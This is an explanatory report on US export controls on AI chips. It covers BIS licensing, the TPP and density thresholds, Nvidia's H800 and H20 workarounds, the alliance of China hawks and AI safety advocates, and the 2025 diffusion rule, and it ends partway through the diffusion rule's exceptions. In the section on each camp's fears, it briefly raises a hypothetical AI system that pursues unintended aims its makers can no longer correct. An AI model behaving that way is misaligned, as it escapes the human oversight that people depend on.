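# AI Chip Export Controls and the Alliance of National-Security Hawks and AI Safety Advocates

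## What the chip controls restrict and who the two camps are

Since October 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government licence before selling the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. This is an export control, a rule that forbids sending certain goods or technology abroad without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. It tightened them in 2023 and issued a worldwide scheme in January 2025, which the next administration dropped four months later. In January 2026 BIS made some sales to China possible, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules again.

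Two groups have backed the policy for different reasons. National-security hawks are officials, lawmakers and analysts who want to hold back China's technology mainly to limit its military and strategic power. AI safety advocates are people and groups who mainly worry about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, through misuse or loss of human control. Both have pressed for limits on the same chips for several years, though they would judge the results by different standards.

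### Why chips

Training and running an AI model both consist mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, over and over, an enormous number of times. An ordinary processor does a few of these operations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), which the American company Nvidia first sold for computer games, does thousands. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Nvidia turned its investment towards AI after 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what was in a photograph. Developers now train the largest models on many thousands of such chips at once, so how fast the chips pass data to one another matters as well as how fast each one calculates. People in the field call this processing power "compute".

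Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from three firms. ABC News reports that factory capacity, memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory) have all struggled to keep up with demand.

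A government can put pressure on a supply chain this narrow. Under what BIS calls the foreign direct product rule, even a chip made abroad can need an American licence if it is made with certain American technology or software. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the targets as "key gateway items", meaning goods that Chinese buyers need and China does not make for itself.

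### How a licence works

The seller applies to BIS for a licence. Under *Part 750*, its regulation on licence applications, BIS examines the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party to the deal and any available intelligence. Within nine days it must act on the application or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that gives no reasoned recommendation in that time is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case can go through three successive committees, and the head of a department that loses in the last one may appeal to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, excluding time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant or having the buyer checked in person.

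In practice, licensing runs less smoothly than the timetable suggests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2025) that the reviewing departments had complained that BIS sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or clashed with its standard terms. GAO also found that the licensing office had 218 posts in 2024, one more than in 2013, although BIS described a much heavier workload. Exporters surveyed by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reported longer reviews and less information about where their applications stood.

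BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the original October rule, set a "presumption of denial" for AI chips bound for China. Under this presumption, officials start from a refusal, and the applicant has to give them a reason to depart from it. This is weaker than a ban. *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a law firm's summary of a House committee report, records that the committee wanted a stricter definition of the presumption for companies on the Entity List, the government's register of foreign parties it considers a security risk. Officials would have to deny applications involving these companies "in essentially every instance", which suggests that they were not already doing so.

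Under "case-by-case review," officials weigh each application on its facts, without presuming an answer. A presumption of denial discourages some companies from applying at all. When BIS moved the Nvidia H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it predicted 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval.

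The controls depend on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips are going. Since 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even for a data centre in a third country. Exporters asked whether this rule still applied after the government stopped enforcing the worldwide scheme of January 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In May, BIS (2026) told them to keep applying for licences.

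### How BIS measures a chip

BIS sorts chips mainly by a number called total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform in theory. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Datasheets usually include that doubling already, so anyone working from a datasheet can simply multiply trillions of operations per second by bit length.

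Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Longer numbers are more precise and take more circuitry. Multiplying speed by bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. In the bureau's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip offers several precisions, the highest result counts. Manufacturers must also use the "dense" speed, which excludes the gain from skipping zeros. That gain often doubles the advertised speed.

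Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip when the controls began to bite, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

The H20, which Nvidia later made for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion:

148 × 16 ≈ 2,370.

On this measure the H20 has some 15% of the H100's power.

The first rule, issued in October 2022, required a licence only for chips that met two thresholds. One was 4,800 on the scale just described, which BIS then called "bits x TOPS" and renamed TPP a year later. The other was a data transfer rate to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's older A100 just met both thresholds, at about 4,990 and 600, and the H100 far exceeded them.

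Nvidia responded with the H800. It matched the H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP was still more than three times the threshold, but its links to other chips were cut to about 400 gigabytes a second. The chip therefore didn't meet the second test for control, and Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. Slower links delay training when thousands of chips work on one model, because each chip spends more time waiting for the others. Engineers can recover some of that time by arranging the work so that less data has to move between chips.

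A year later, in October 2023, BIS wrote that chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link-speed test, so the H800's TPP alone was enough to require a licence. BIS announced this change in its summary of the new rule. In one reply to public comments in the rule itself, it wrote that it had kept the test, but the final list of controlled chips contains no such limit.

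In its place BIS added "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. The revised rule has two grades of control for data-centre chips:

- The stricter grade covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.
- The lighter grade covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. For these the seller could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection, in place of a full licence application.

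Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, fall outside both grades if their TPP is below 4,800.

The rules include density to stop designers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a designer cut an H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, under the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could wire four together to recover the original. But each would have the same density as the H100, about 19, so the stricter grade would still cover them. To get below the TPP floor of 1,600, the designer would have to cut the H100 into ten chips of about 1,580 each, and the buyer would have to wire all ten together.

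Nvidia took the opposite approach with the H20, using a large chip of about 814 square millimetres but offering only a fraction of the processing power that a chip that size can support. Its TPP is 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold in the first half of the lighter grade, which another 2% of processing power would have crossed. Its density is 2,370 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is below the 3.2 threshold in the second half. The lighter grade therefore does not cover the H20.

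| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 was a better product than its TPP suggests. Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor can read from its memory, and the H20's was higher than the H100's. Memory bandwidth matters a great deal for running a finished model, as opposed to training one. The government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025. The BIS rule of January 2026 caps both memory bandwidth, at 6,500 gigabytes a second, and TPP, at 21,000, for chips that qualify for case-by-case review.

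Regulators now also use TPP to measure whole data centres. Through remote access, Chinese companies can rent chips over the internet, including chips they could not buy. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a total of more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, to companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies.

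### What each camp fears and what it would call success

The 2022 rules reflect the hawks' fears. In them, BIS stated that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. Hawks who accept this account want the United States to stay well ahead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the aim was "as large a lead as possible", a phrase that a commenter quoted back to BIS in 2023. On this view, the controls succeed if China's military and AI developers have far less compute than America's for years to come. How fast American companies develop AI is a separate question, and most hawks would like them to move fast.

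AI safety advocates worry about the technology regardless of who owns it. Someone might use a powerful model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, or a system might pursue aims that its makers did not intend and could no longer correct. These advocates are interested in chips because they are scarce physical objects that a government can count and perhaps trace, while software and ideas are easy to copy. Limiting chips could reduce the number of developers able to build a dangerous system and allow more time for research on making such systems safe. It could also give governments a way to check what large data centres are doing. This camp wants to prevent a catastrophe, and to that end it wants slower or better-supervised development in the United States as much as in China. Safety advocates disagree about whether the existing controls further these goals.

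Two hypothetical cases show how the camps differ. If an American company years ahead of any Chinese rival trained a system that nobody could control, hawks would still have the lead they sought, but safety advocates would see the result as a catastrophe. If Washington and Beijing agreed to cap the size of training runs and let inspectors in, many safety advocates would gladly give up some of the American lead in exchange. A typical hawk would expect China to cheat and would rather keep the advantage in chips.

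Chipmakers, and officials who share their view, form a third party that believes America is stronger when the world, China included, depends on American chips. They fear that Huawei and other Chinese firms will fill the market that Nvidia has to leave, use the income to improve, and eventually supply the hardware and software that everyone else builds on. Early versions of this argument appear in the public comments that BIS answered in 2023. One commenter pointed out that companies often reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, and another wrote that the controls had already given China's own materials suppliers a significant boost. BIS conceded that Chinese firms might get an opening and promised to watch for it. By January 2026, BIS was defending case-by-case review of H200 sales as necessary for "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI.

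The chipmakers' side also argues from national security. Its main disagreement with the hawks is over whether China would build its own AI chips just as quickly if it could buy American ones. If it would, each sale adds to China's compute without making China dependent on American chips in the long run. If sales would slow Huawei down, refusing them helps Huawei develop its chips faster, a drawback the hawks don't account for.

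These labels describe arguments better than people, since the same person can make both camps' arguments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has defended chip controls as a way to keep democracies ahead of China and to gain time for safety research. A hawk who fears an AI-assisted Chinese cyberattack and a safety advocate who fears misuse of AI may be worried about much the same event. One member of the public who wrote in support of the 2022 rule praised it for addressing the military use of supercomputers and warned in the same comment that unmonitored AI could become a threat to the whole world, to which BIS replied only that it agreed.

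## How two arguments led to the same rule, 2019 to 2023

Between 2019 and 2021 a small group of researchers in Washington came to believe that a government able to withhold AI chips could slow AI development almost anywhere else. Some mainly wanted to slow China, others worried about the technology itself, and at least one gave both reasons in the same testimony. Several of them then joined the Biden White House, where they drew up the plan that became the October 2022 rule.

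### The hawks' argument

The hawks' case for restricting chips has five premises:

1. AI will add greatly to military and intelligence power.
2. China's armed forces can use whatever AI its companies build.
3. Developers with more compute build better AI.
4. China cannot make enough advanced chips, and the United States and its allies can refuse to sell them.
5. The United States should keep the largest lead it can, because a lead of fixed size no longer protects it.

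Chris McGuire worked on the controls at the National Security Council (NSC), the President's foreign policy staff. In *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, he recalls expecting AI to run wartime logistics, make better battlefield decisions than commanders and give its owner an advantage in cyberspace. These were still forecasts in 2021, because nobody had built such systems.

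The rule covers all of China, not only its military, because Chinese companies have ties to the military. Tarun Chhabra, then the NSC's senior director for technology and now at Anthropic, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that Chinese cloud companies already serve the security agencies and will obviously offer them AI too. Sullivan says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* that Washington has no meaningful way to enforce a rule that allows chips in for civilian purposes only. If Washington could enforce such a rule, the same reasoning would support a much narrower ban.

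Ben Buchanan, who advised the White House on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the strongest evidence for the importance of compute came from a 2020 paper on "scaling laws" by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. They trained language models of many sizes and found that the models' error in predicting text fell steadily as training compute rose, roughly as

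error ∝ compute^(−0.05).

Ten times the compute therefore cut the error by about 11%, and twice the compute cut it by about 3%. Those are small gains for a lot of hardware, so the policy also depended on the assumption that small reductions in error would add up to large new abilities as companies kept multiplying their compute. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis and Hsia, 2026), which draws on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, reports that the NSC team expected AI's abilities to grow exponentially with compute, so that even a modest restriction would matter a great deal later if it came early. McGuire remembers colleagues who had no doubt that the trend would hold, while he thought it a strong possibility.

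Some of the best evidence that China lacks chips comes from Chinese buyers. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Greg Allen's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, quotes Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. "Money has never been the problem for us," Liang said in 2024; the problem was the ban on advanced chips. Allen, a former Pentagon official, thinks compute is almost certainly America's largest advantage over China in AI. In Brookings' *US-China Relations Through the Lens of Technology Competition* (2022), a week before the rule came out, Chhabra described how the administration chose what to restrict. He said it made no sense to control something that China could reproduce overnight or that a foreign firm would sell instead. His main example of a technology worth controlling was chipmaking equipment.

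Two weeks earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) had said that the United States used to work on a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead. With technologies as basic as advanced chips, he argued, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also said that sanctions had reduced Russia's army to using chips from dishwashers, which showed that export controls could weaken an adversary as well as protect American technology. Kevin Wolf, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

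Chhabra traces the older approach to the 1990s. He says the idea of staying two generations ahead caught on only after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no major rival preparing to fight it, and that Washington never pursued such a lead over the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

AI gave officials a more technical reason to drop the two-generation gap, because a buyer can make up for older chips by using more of them. On the TPP scale, one H100 equals about 3.2 of the older A100s (15,800 ÷ 4,990), so a company could match the H100's computing power with A100s if it paid for the extra chips and electricity and accepted some loss of speed from connecting them. According to Chivvis and Hsia, most officials assumed that China would find ways around the limits of energy and cost.

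Officials pursuing the new goal of the largest possible lead cannot tell when they have done enough. Sullivan promised a "small yard" of restricted technologies behind a "high fence", but one former senior official told Chivvis and Hsia that the phrase meant "too many things to too many people", even inside the administration.

### The safety argument

AI safety advocates became interested in chips by asking which part of AI development a government could oversee. Data and algorithms are too easy to copy, and skilled people can change employers or countries, so they focused on compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, gives the fullest version of this argument. It appeared more than a year after the October 2022 rule, too late to have prompted it, but it brings together ideas that researchers had discussed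 for some time under the name "compute governance".

Large training runs are detectable, the paper argues, because they take thousands of chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Compute is excludable: a chip can be in only one place, and a seller can refuse to supply it. It is also quantifiable. A regulator who knows that a company has 10,000 H100s can estimate what it could do with them in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). If the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, the total would be

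10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations,

which gives a rough limit on the size of the model the company could have trained. And since so few firms design and make the chips, a government that can direct a handful of companies can apply a rule almost everywhere.

None of this favours export controls in particular. A government could use the same properties domestically to register large data centres or make developers report their biggest training runs. To justify a ban on sales, safety advocates also need to show that the world is safer when fewer developers have powerful AI.

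*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay for people who work on AI policy, briefly states that existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, grows as powerful AI spreads, and that export controls slow the spread. A hypothetical calculation shows why the number of developers might matter. If each developer of a dangerous system independently had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10% with five developers (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 33% with twenty. Real developers differ in how careful they are, so removing a careful one would reduce the risk less than removing a reckless one.

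Competition may also make each developer less careful. A company that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can spend three months testing a new model and still release it first, but if its lead is only one month, its managers will feel pressure to shorten the tests. If there were fewer companies at the frontier, they would also find it easier to agree on common precautions.

Export controls on China relieve only part of this pressure, because American companies still race one another. Some safety researchers later objected to the controls on this and other grounds.

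### Shared premises and separate aims

Both arguments depend on compute driving AI progress and on governments being able to control the chip supply chain. If a better algorithm could make most of the chips unnecessary, or if China could soon make its own in large numbers, neither camp would gain much from the rule.

The national-security argument for the controls depends less on AI becoming extremely powerful than the safety argument does. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Buchanan said that denying China the chips would hinder nuclear weapons design and codebreaking even if AI disappointed. McGuire likewise thought the policy was worthwhile whether or not the scaling laws held. Safety advocates, by contrast, would have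 little reason to care how many companies had AI if it turned out to be ordinary software.

Hawks and safety advocates also disagree about who should have the technology. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* supports the controls but admits that people can agree powerful AI would be better in fewer hands without agreeing on whose. For a hawk the answer is obvious. A safety advocate has to argue that American companies, under American law, would be safer custodians than Chinese ones, or at least that some limit is better than none.

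Sullivan's later remarks suggest that he supported the controls without adopting the safety argument. Speaking to The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, he divided the questions AI raises into security, economics, society and existential matters, and called the last group "too imponderable at the moment". He said he took those questions seriously but felt less equipped to answer them. He said the "original impetus" for the controls was to avoid giving a competitor something it could use against the United States. He had also opened talks with Beijing about AI risk, which many safety advocates wanted, but he expected competition to continue whatever the two sides agreed.

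The camps can mean different things by the same words. Buchanan says a lead in compute buys time, and that a government that wastes that time deserves "zero points". He wants the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use it to adopt AI faster. Safety advocates who talk about buying time mean time to learn how to control AI systems, and many would use it to slow down.

### From research papers to the White House

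The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded much of the early research on AI risk. Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Matheny has described such threats as a neglected subject and said "it's hard to think of a topic more important than human survival".

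CSET's researchers looked for the point in the chip supply chain where outside pressure would work best. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn proposed that the United States and its allies withhold chipmaking equipment so that China would have to keep buying chips from abroad. In September 2020, Matheny also urged a House committee to seek international controls on equipment. The October 2022 rule restricted equipment too, but unlike these early proposals, it also cut off China's access to the best chips.

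In March 2021 Khan told senators that controls would help democracies keep their lead in advanced chips. In the same testimony he recommended looking for ways to work with China, to "build confidence and avoid races to the bottom". The second aim comes from the safety argument, and few documents from the period put both aims so close together.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and which included Matheny. Its final report, in 2021, made the more conventional recommendation that the United States stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in advanced chips. Sullivan dropped that approach the following year, in a speech to the commission's successor organisation.

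By then several of these people worked in the White House. Chhabra and Khan had come to the NSC from CSET, and McGuire had been a research director at the commission. Matheny was simultaneously deputy assistant to the President, the NSC's coordinator for technology, and deputy director of the White House science office, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024). He left to run the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, a few months before the rule came out.

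### Making the October 2022 rule

Chivvis and Hsia date the decision in principle to the summer of 2021, when the President's senior security officials approved an internal strategy paper by the NSC's technology staff. McGuire and Chhabra led the search for choke points in the supply chain and the legal means to use them. Their team consulted the Pentagon, which feared that China's military was catching up, and talked informally with the leading AI companies. The team had a plan ready by late 2021.

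They borrowed the legal means from the first Trump administration, which in 2020 had used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, on the grounds that TSMC's factories depended on American technology. McGuire says the NSC adapted this approach to cut a whole country off from certain types of chips, instead of cutting one company off from all of them.

The plan then stalled for nearly a year while departments argued over how far to go. Officials kept it fairly secret so that China would not learn its scale. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded angrily. One official told Chivvis and Hsia that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". On 26 August the government privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China, and on 7 October BIS published the full rule, about eight weeks before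 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In public, the government mostly cited weapons and supercomputers to justify the rule. Chhabra has since told ChinaTalk that the development of language models was "a big focus" in 2022, but that the chips' use in modeling nuclear explosions and designing weapons was easiest for people to understand. He said the chips did have those uses, though not on a scale that the controls would really affect. His account suggests that future AI weighed more in officials' reasoning than the weapons described in the rule.

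The officials shared safety advocates' belief in scaling, but AI safety may not have been their main concern. A hawk who expects AI to become very powerful also has more reason to keep it from China, and the reasons that Chhabra, Buchanan and McGuire give for the rule are military and strategic.

Buchanan's regrets are also those of a hawk. He wishes the government had controlled high-bandwidth memory sooner and set limits on performance density in 2022, a year before it did. He would have considered using the foreign direct product rule to impose a near-total ban on chipmaking equipment, instead of negotiating at length with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

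### Doubts inside the administration

The most determined opposition came from Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, who thought it better to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Chivvis and Hsia report that Treasury officials expected China to catch up regardless, and reasoned that having American chips inside Chinese systems would give Washington more leverage in any future negotiation over AI. Like the chipmakers, the officials feared that a cut-off would spur China to build its own industry.

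Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, tended to agree, although she oversaw BIS. In December 2024, near the end of her term, she told the Wall Street Journal that the controls were "speed bumps" and that spending on American industry mattered more. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, gave the controls somewhat more weight. He described them as an "impediment over here" while the $52 billion CHIPS Act, which pays for chip factories and research in the United States, helped America to "run faster over there".

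The NSC answered that China had already decided to replace American suppliers. Chhabra says that China's industrial policy in sector after sector has been to buy a product until Chinese firms can make it, then push the foreign supplier out. On this view, China would not stay dependent on American chips for long, and each chip sold in the meantime would help its military.

Allen's evidence partly supports each side. Chinese leaders reacted strongly when Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in 2018. The following year, the Chinese memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people from its own staff and its suppliers working to remove American technology from its production, even though no significant controls applied to it yet. The Treasury was therefore right that restrictions, or even the fear of them, make Chinese firms want independence. But China also came to dominate solar cells,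 where the United States had imposed no controls. Allen concludes that the speed of China's progress depends more on how hard a technology is to master than on whether Washington restricts it. Chipmaking equipment is very hard to master, which supports the NSC's argument for some years, though perhaps not indefinitely.

Industry fought the plan too. One NSC official described the lobbying by Nvidia and others as a "scorched-earth campaign", but The Wire China reports that the 2022 controls caught Nvidia off guard. Both accounts could be right if most of the lobbying came after the private notice in August, but neither makes the timing clear.

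President Biden sided with the NSC, but the disagreement delayed the rule and made the rollout more cautious. Officials also chose to update the limits about once a year as chips improved.

Buchanan thinks the best objection was that the government could not enforce such a rule, because BIS had too little money and Chinese companies had too many subsidiaries. He never heard this objection at the time. He rejects its conclusion, but he wishes he had strengthened enforcement from the start.

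### The dispute over philanthropic influence

A year after the rule, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Politico, the network was pressing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, a focus that might crowd out other concerns and benefit AI companies tied to the network. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, named OpenAI and Anthropic among those companies and called the influence covert.

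The Horizon Institute, which ran the fellowship, replied in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for their views. The same article counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That split makes a partisan motive unlikely, but it doesn't address Politico's complaint that a single foundation had decided which dangers deserved experts.

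Buchanan had to defend his own position. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law, lets outside institutions lend staff to the government and keep paying them. In the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, he said that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that presidents of both parties had hired AI experts this way.

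Some people close to the funders thought the critics had a point. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, and many of its members consider AI one of the gravest threats. In a discussion on the movement's online forum titled *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter said the strategy of seeking influence inside AI companies deserved debate. The commenter cited an activist's complaint that funders avoided supporting public campaigns for a pause in AI development for fear of losing that influence.

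The evidence of influence on the chip controls is strong but limited. Open Philanthropy paid to launch CSET, and former CSET staff played a large part in planning the rule. Buchanan says that he and others had worked out the theory in 2019 and 2020, before they entered government. But the evidence of these officials' importance comes mainly from the officials themselves, and Chivvis and Hsia caution that some of their interviewees may have overstated their own importance. Politico's report on the fellows is much weaker evidence, because it describes people who held their posts in 2023, a year after the original rule.

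The further claim that the foundation's fear of AI catastrophe determined what the government did is an inference from careers and grants. The Pentagon had its own reasons for wanting the controls, and the first Trump administration had used similar measures against Huawei without CSET alumni in the White House. The President made the final choice between the NSC's position and the Treasury's. Without CSET, the United States would probably still have restricted some technology sales to China, but perhaps later and with less attention to chips used to train AI models.

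The funders' ties to AI companies remained contentious. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. That November, Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving.

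## The AI diffusion rule and its repeal, 2024 to May 2025

In October 2023, BIS tightened the chip controls and extended them to more countries, including some in the Middle East. American companies now needed a licence to equip a large data centre in the Gulf. Officials who agreed that China should not have the best chips differed on how far to trust governments that dealt with both Washington and Beijing.

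### The dispute over G42

In 2024 Microsoft made a $1.5 billion deal with G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The Biden administration allowed it reluctantly. The Center for European Policy Analysis's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls* reports that the administration required G42 to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers. G42 reportedly sold its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment, but the export licences still came slowly. Winter-Levy (2024) reports in *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait. Emirati sources told him that China's government was citing the delay as evidence that the United States was an arrogant and unreliable partner.

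Both factions in the administration saw China as the main danger. *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024), an opinion article from the Center for a New American Security, describes and supports one faction, led by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, that wanted to share American AI technology with partners so that Chinese companies could not dominate their markets. Microsoft and G42 had already shown how such a partnership might spread American technology further. In May 2024 they announced a $1 billion investment in Kenya that included a data centre and cloud services, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East.

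The other faction feared that chips or AI models would leak from the UAE to China, and influential Republicans in Congress had similar doubts about Microsoft's plans. A government can gain access to the machines in a data centre on its own soil, and Chinese spies might find it easier to work in the Gulf than in Virginia. Winter-Levy mentions that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information, even though the company's computers were not in Saudi Arabia.

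The argument for sharing depended on China being able to offer an alternative. Winter-Levy thought China could not make enough advanced chips for itself and so was unlikely to export many. If that was right, a Gulf state that Washington turned down would have had no other supplier for a large training cluster, at least for some years. China could compete sooner in inference (running finished models), which may need fewer of the best chips. Saudi Arabia, which also faced American restrictions, had recently invested $400 million in the Chinese AI company Zhipu.

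### Control, diffusion and leverage

From dozens of interviews, Winter-Levy identified three strategies for exporting AI: control, diffusion and leverage.

Supporters of control want to keep the best chips and models within a small group of allied countries. Many of these supporters are hawks, but safety advocates can support the strategy too, because it would leave fewer countries racing to build the most advanced AI.

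Supporters of diffusion wanted to sell chips widely and quickly, before Chinese suppliers became established. They pointed out that American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries grow. They also argued that Britain's attempt to restrict exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly caused British manufacturers to lose customers. Most chipmakers and large technology companies favoured some version of this strategy.

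Under a strategy of leverage, Washington would sell chips in return for concessions. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on compute governance, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted concessions on AI itself. A buyer's government might have to report AI incidents, protect models from theft and require data centres to check who their customers are. Other supporters of the strategy would ask for almost anything useful, such as less trade with Huawei or a favourable vote at the United Nations.

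Much of the disagreement is about how soon AI will transform economies and armies. If it happens suddenly and within a few years, even a short delay for rivals could matter a great deal. If AI spreads over decades, as electricity did, the countries that use it most widely will gain the most, and withholding chips will mainly drive away the seller's customers.

Winter-Levy thought the Biden administration was moving towards using access to chips as leverage, and he warned of a diplomatic problem with giving each country its own allocation. One industry source told him the allocations would create a "trustometer", a public measure of how much the United States trusted each government.

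### How the rule worked

BIS published the AI diffusion rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Despite its name, the rule was closer to control and leverage than to the strategy Winter-Levy calls diffusion. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of its provisions and until January 2026 to meet some security requirements.

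The rule required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country in the world. It then made exceptions, which sorted countries into three tiers:

- The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies from these places could buy chips there without a licence if they promised not to pass them on to outsiders or rent outsiders enough compute to train the largest models.
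- The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran. The strict rules for them stayed as they were.
- The middle tier was everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE.

BIS would normally approve licences for a middle-tier country until the chips it had licensed there reached a total of 790 million TPP, the measure of processing power in American rules. It would then refuse any more. The cap covered the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Since an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800,

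790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

The law firm Perkins Coie's guide to the rule, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, gives the same figure. A government that promised to protect the chips could have its cap doubled, to about 100,000. Because BIS set the cap in TPP, a country that bought newer chips with twice the processing power of an H100 would have got half as many. India and Luxembourg had the same cap.

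Buyers could obtain chips outside the cap in two ways. One was an exception for small orders. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, unless it or its parent company was based in the bottom tier. These chips did not count towards a country's cap because BIS counted only licensed ones. The exception covered universities and ordinary businesses, but a smuggler might also have used it through several front companies.

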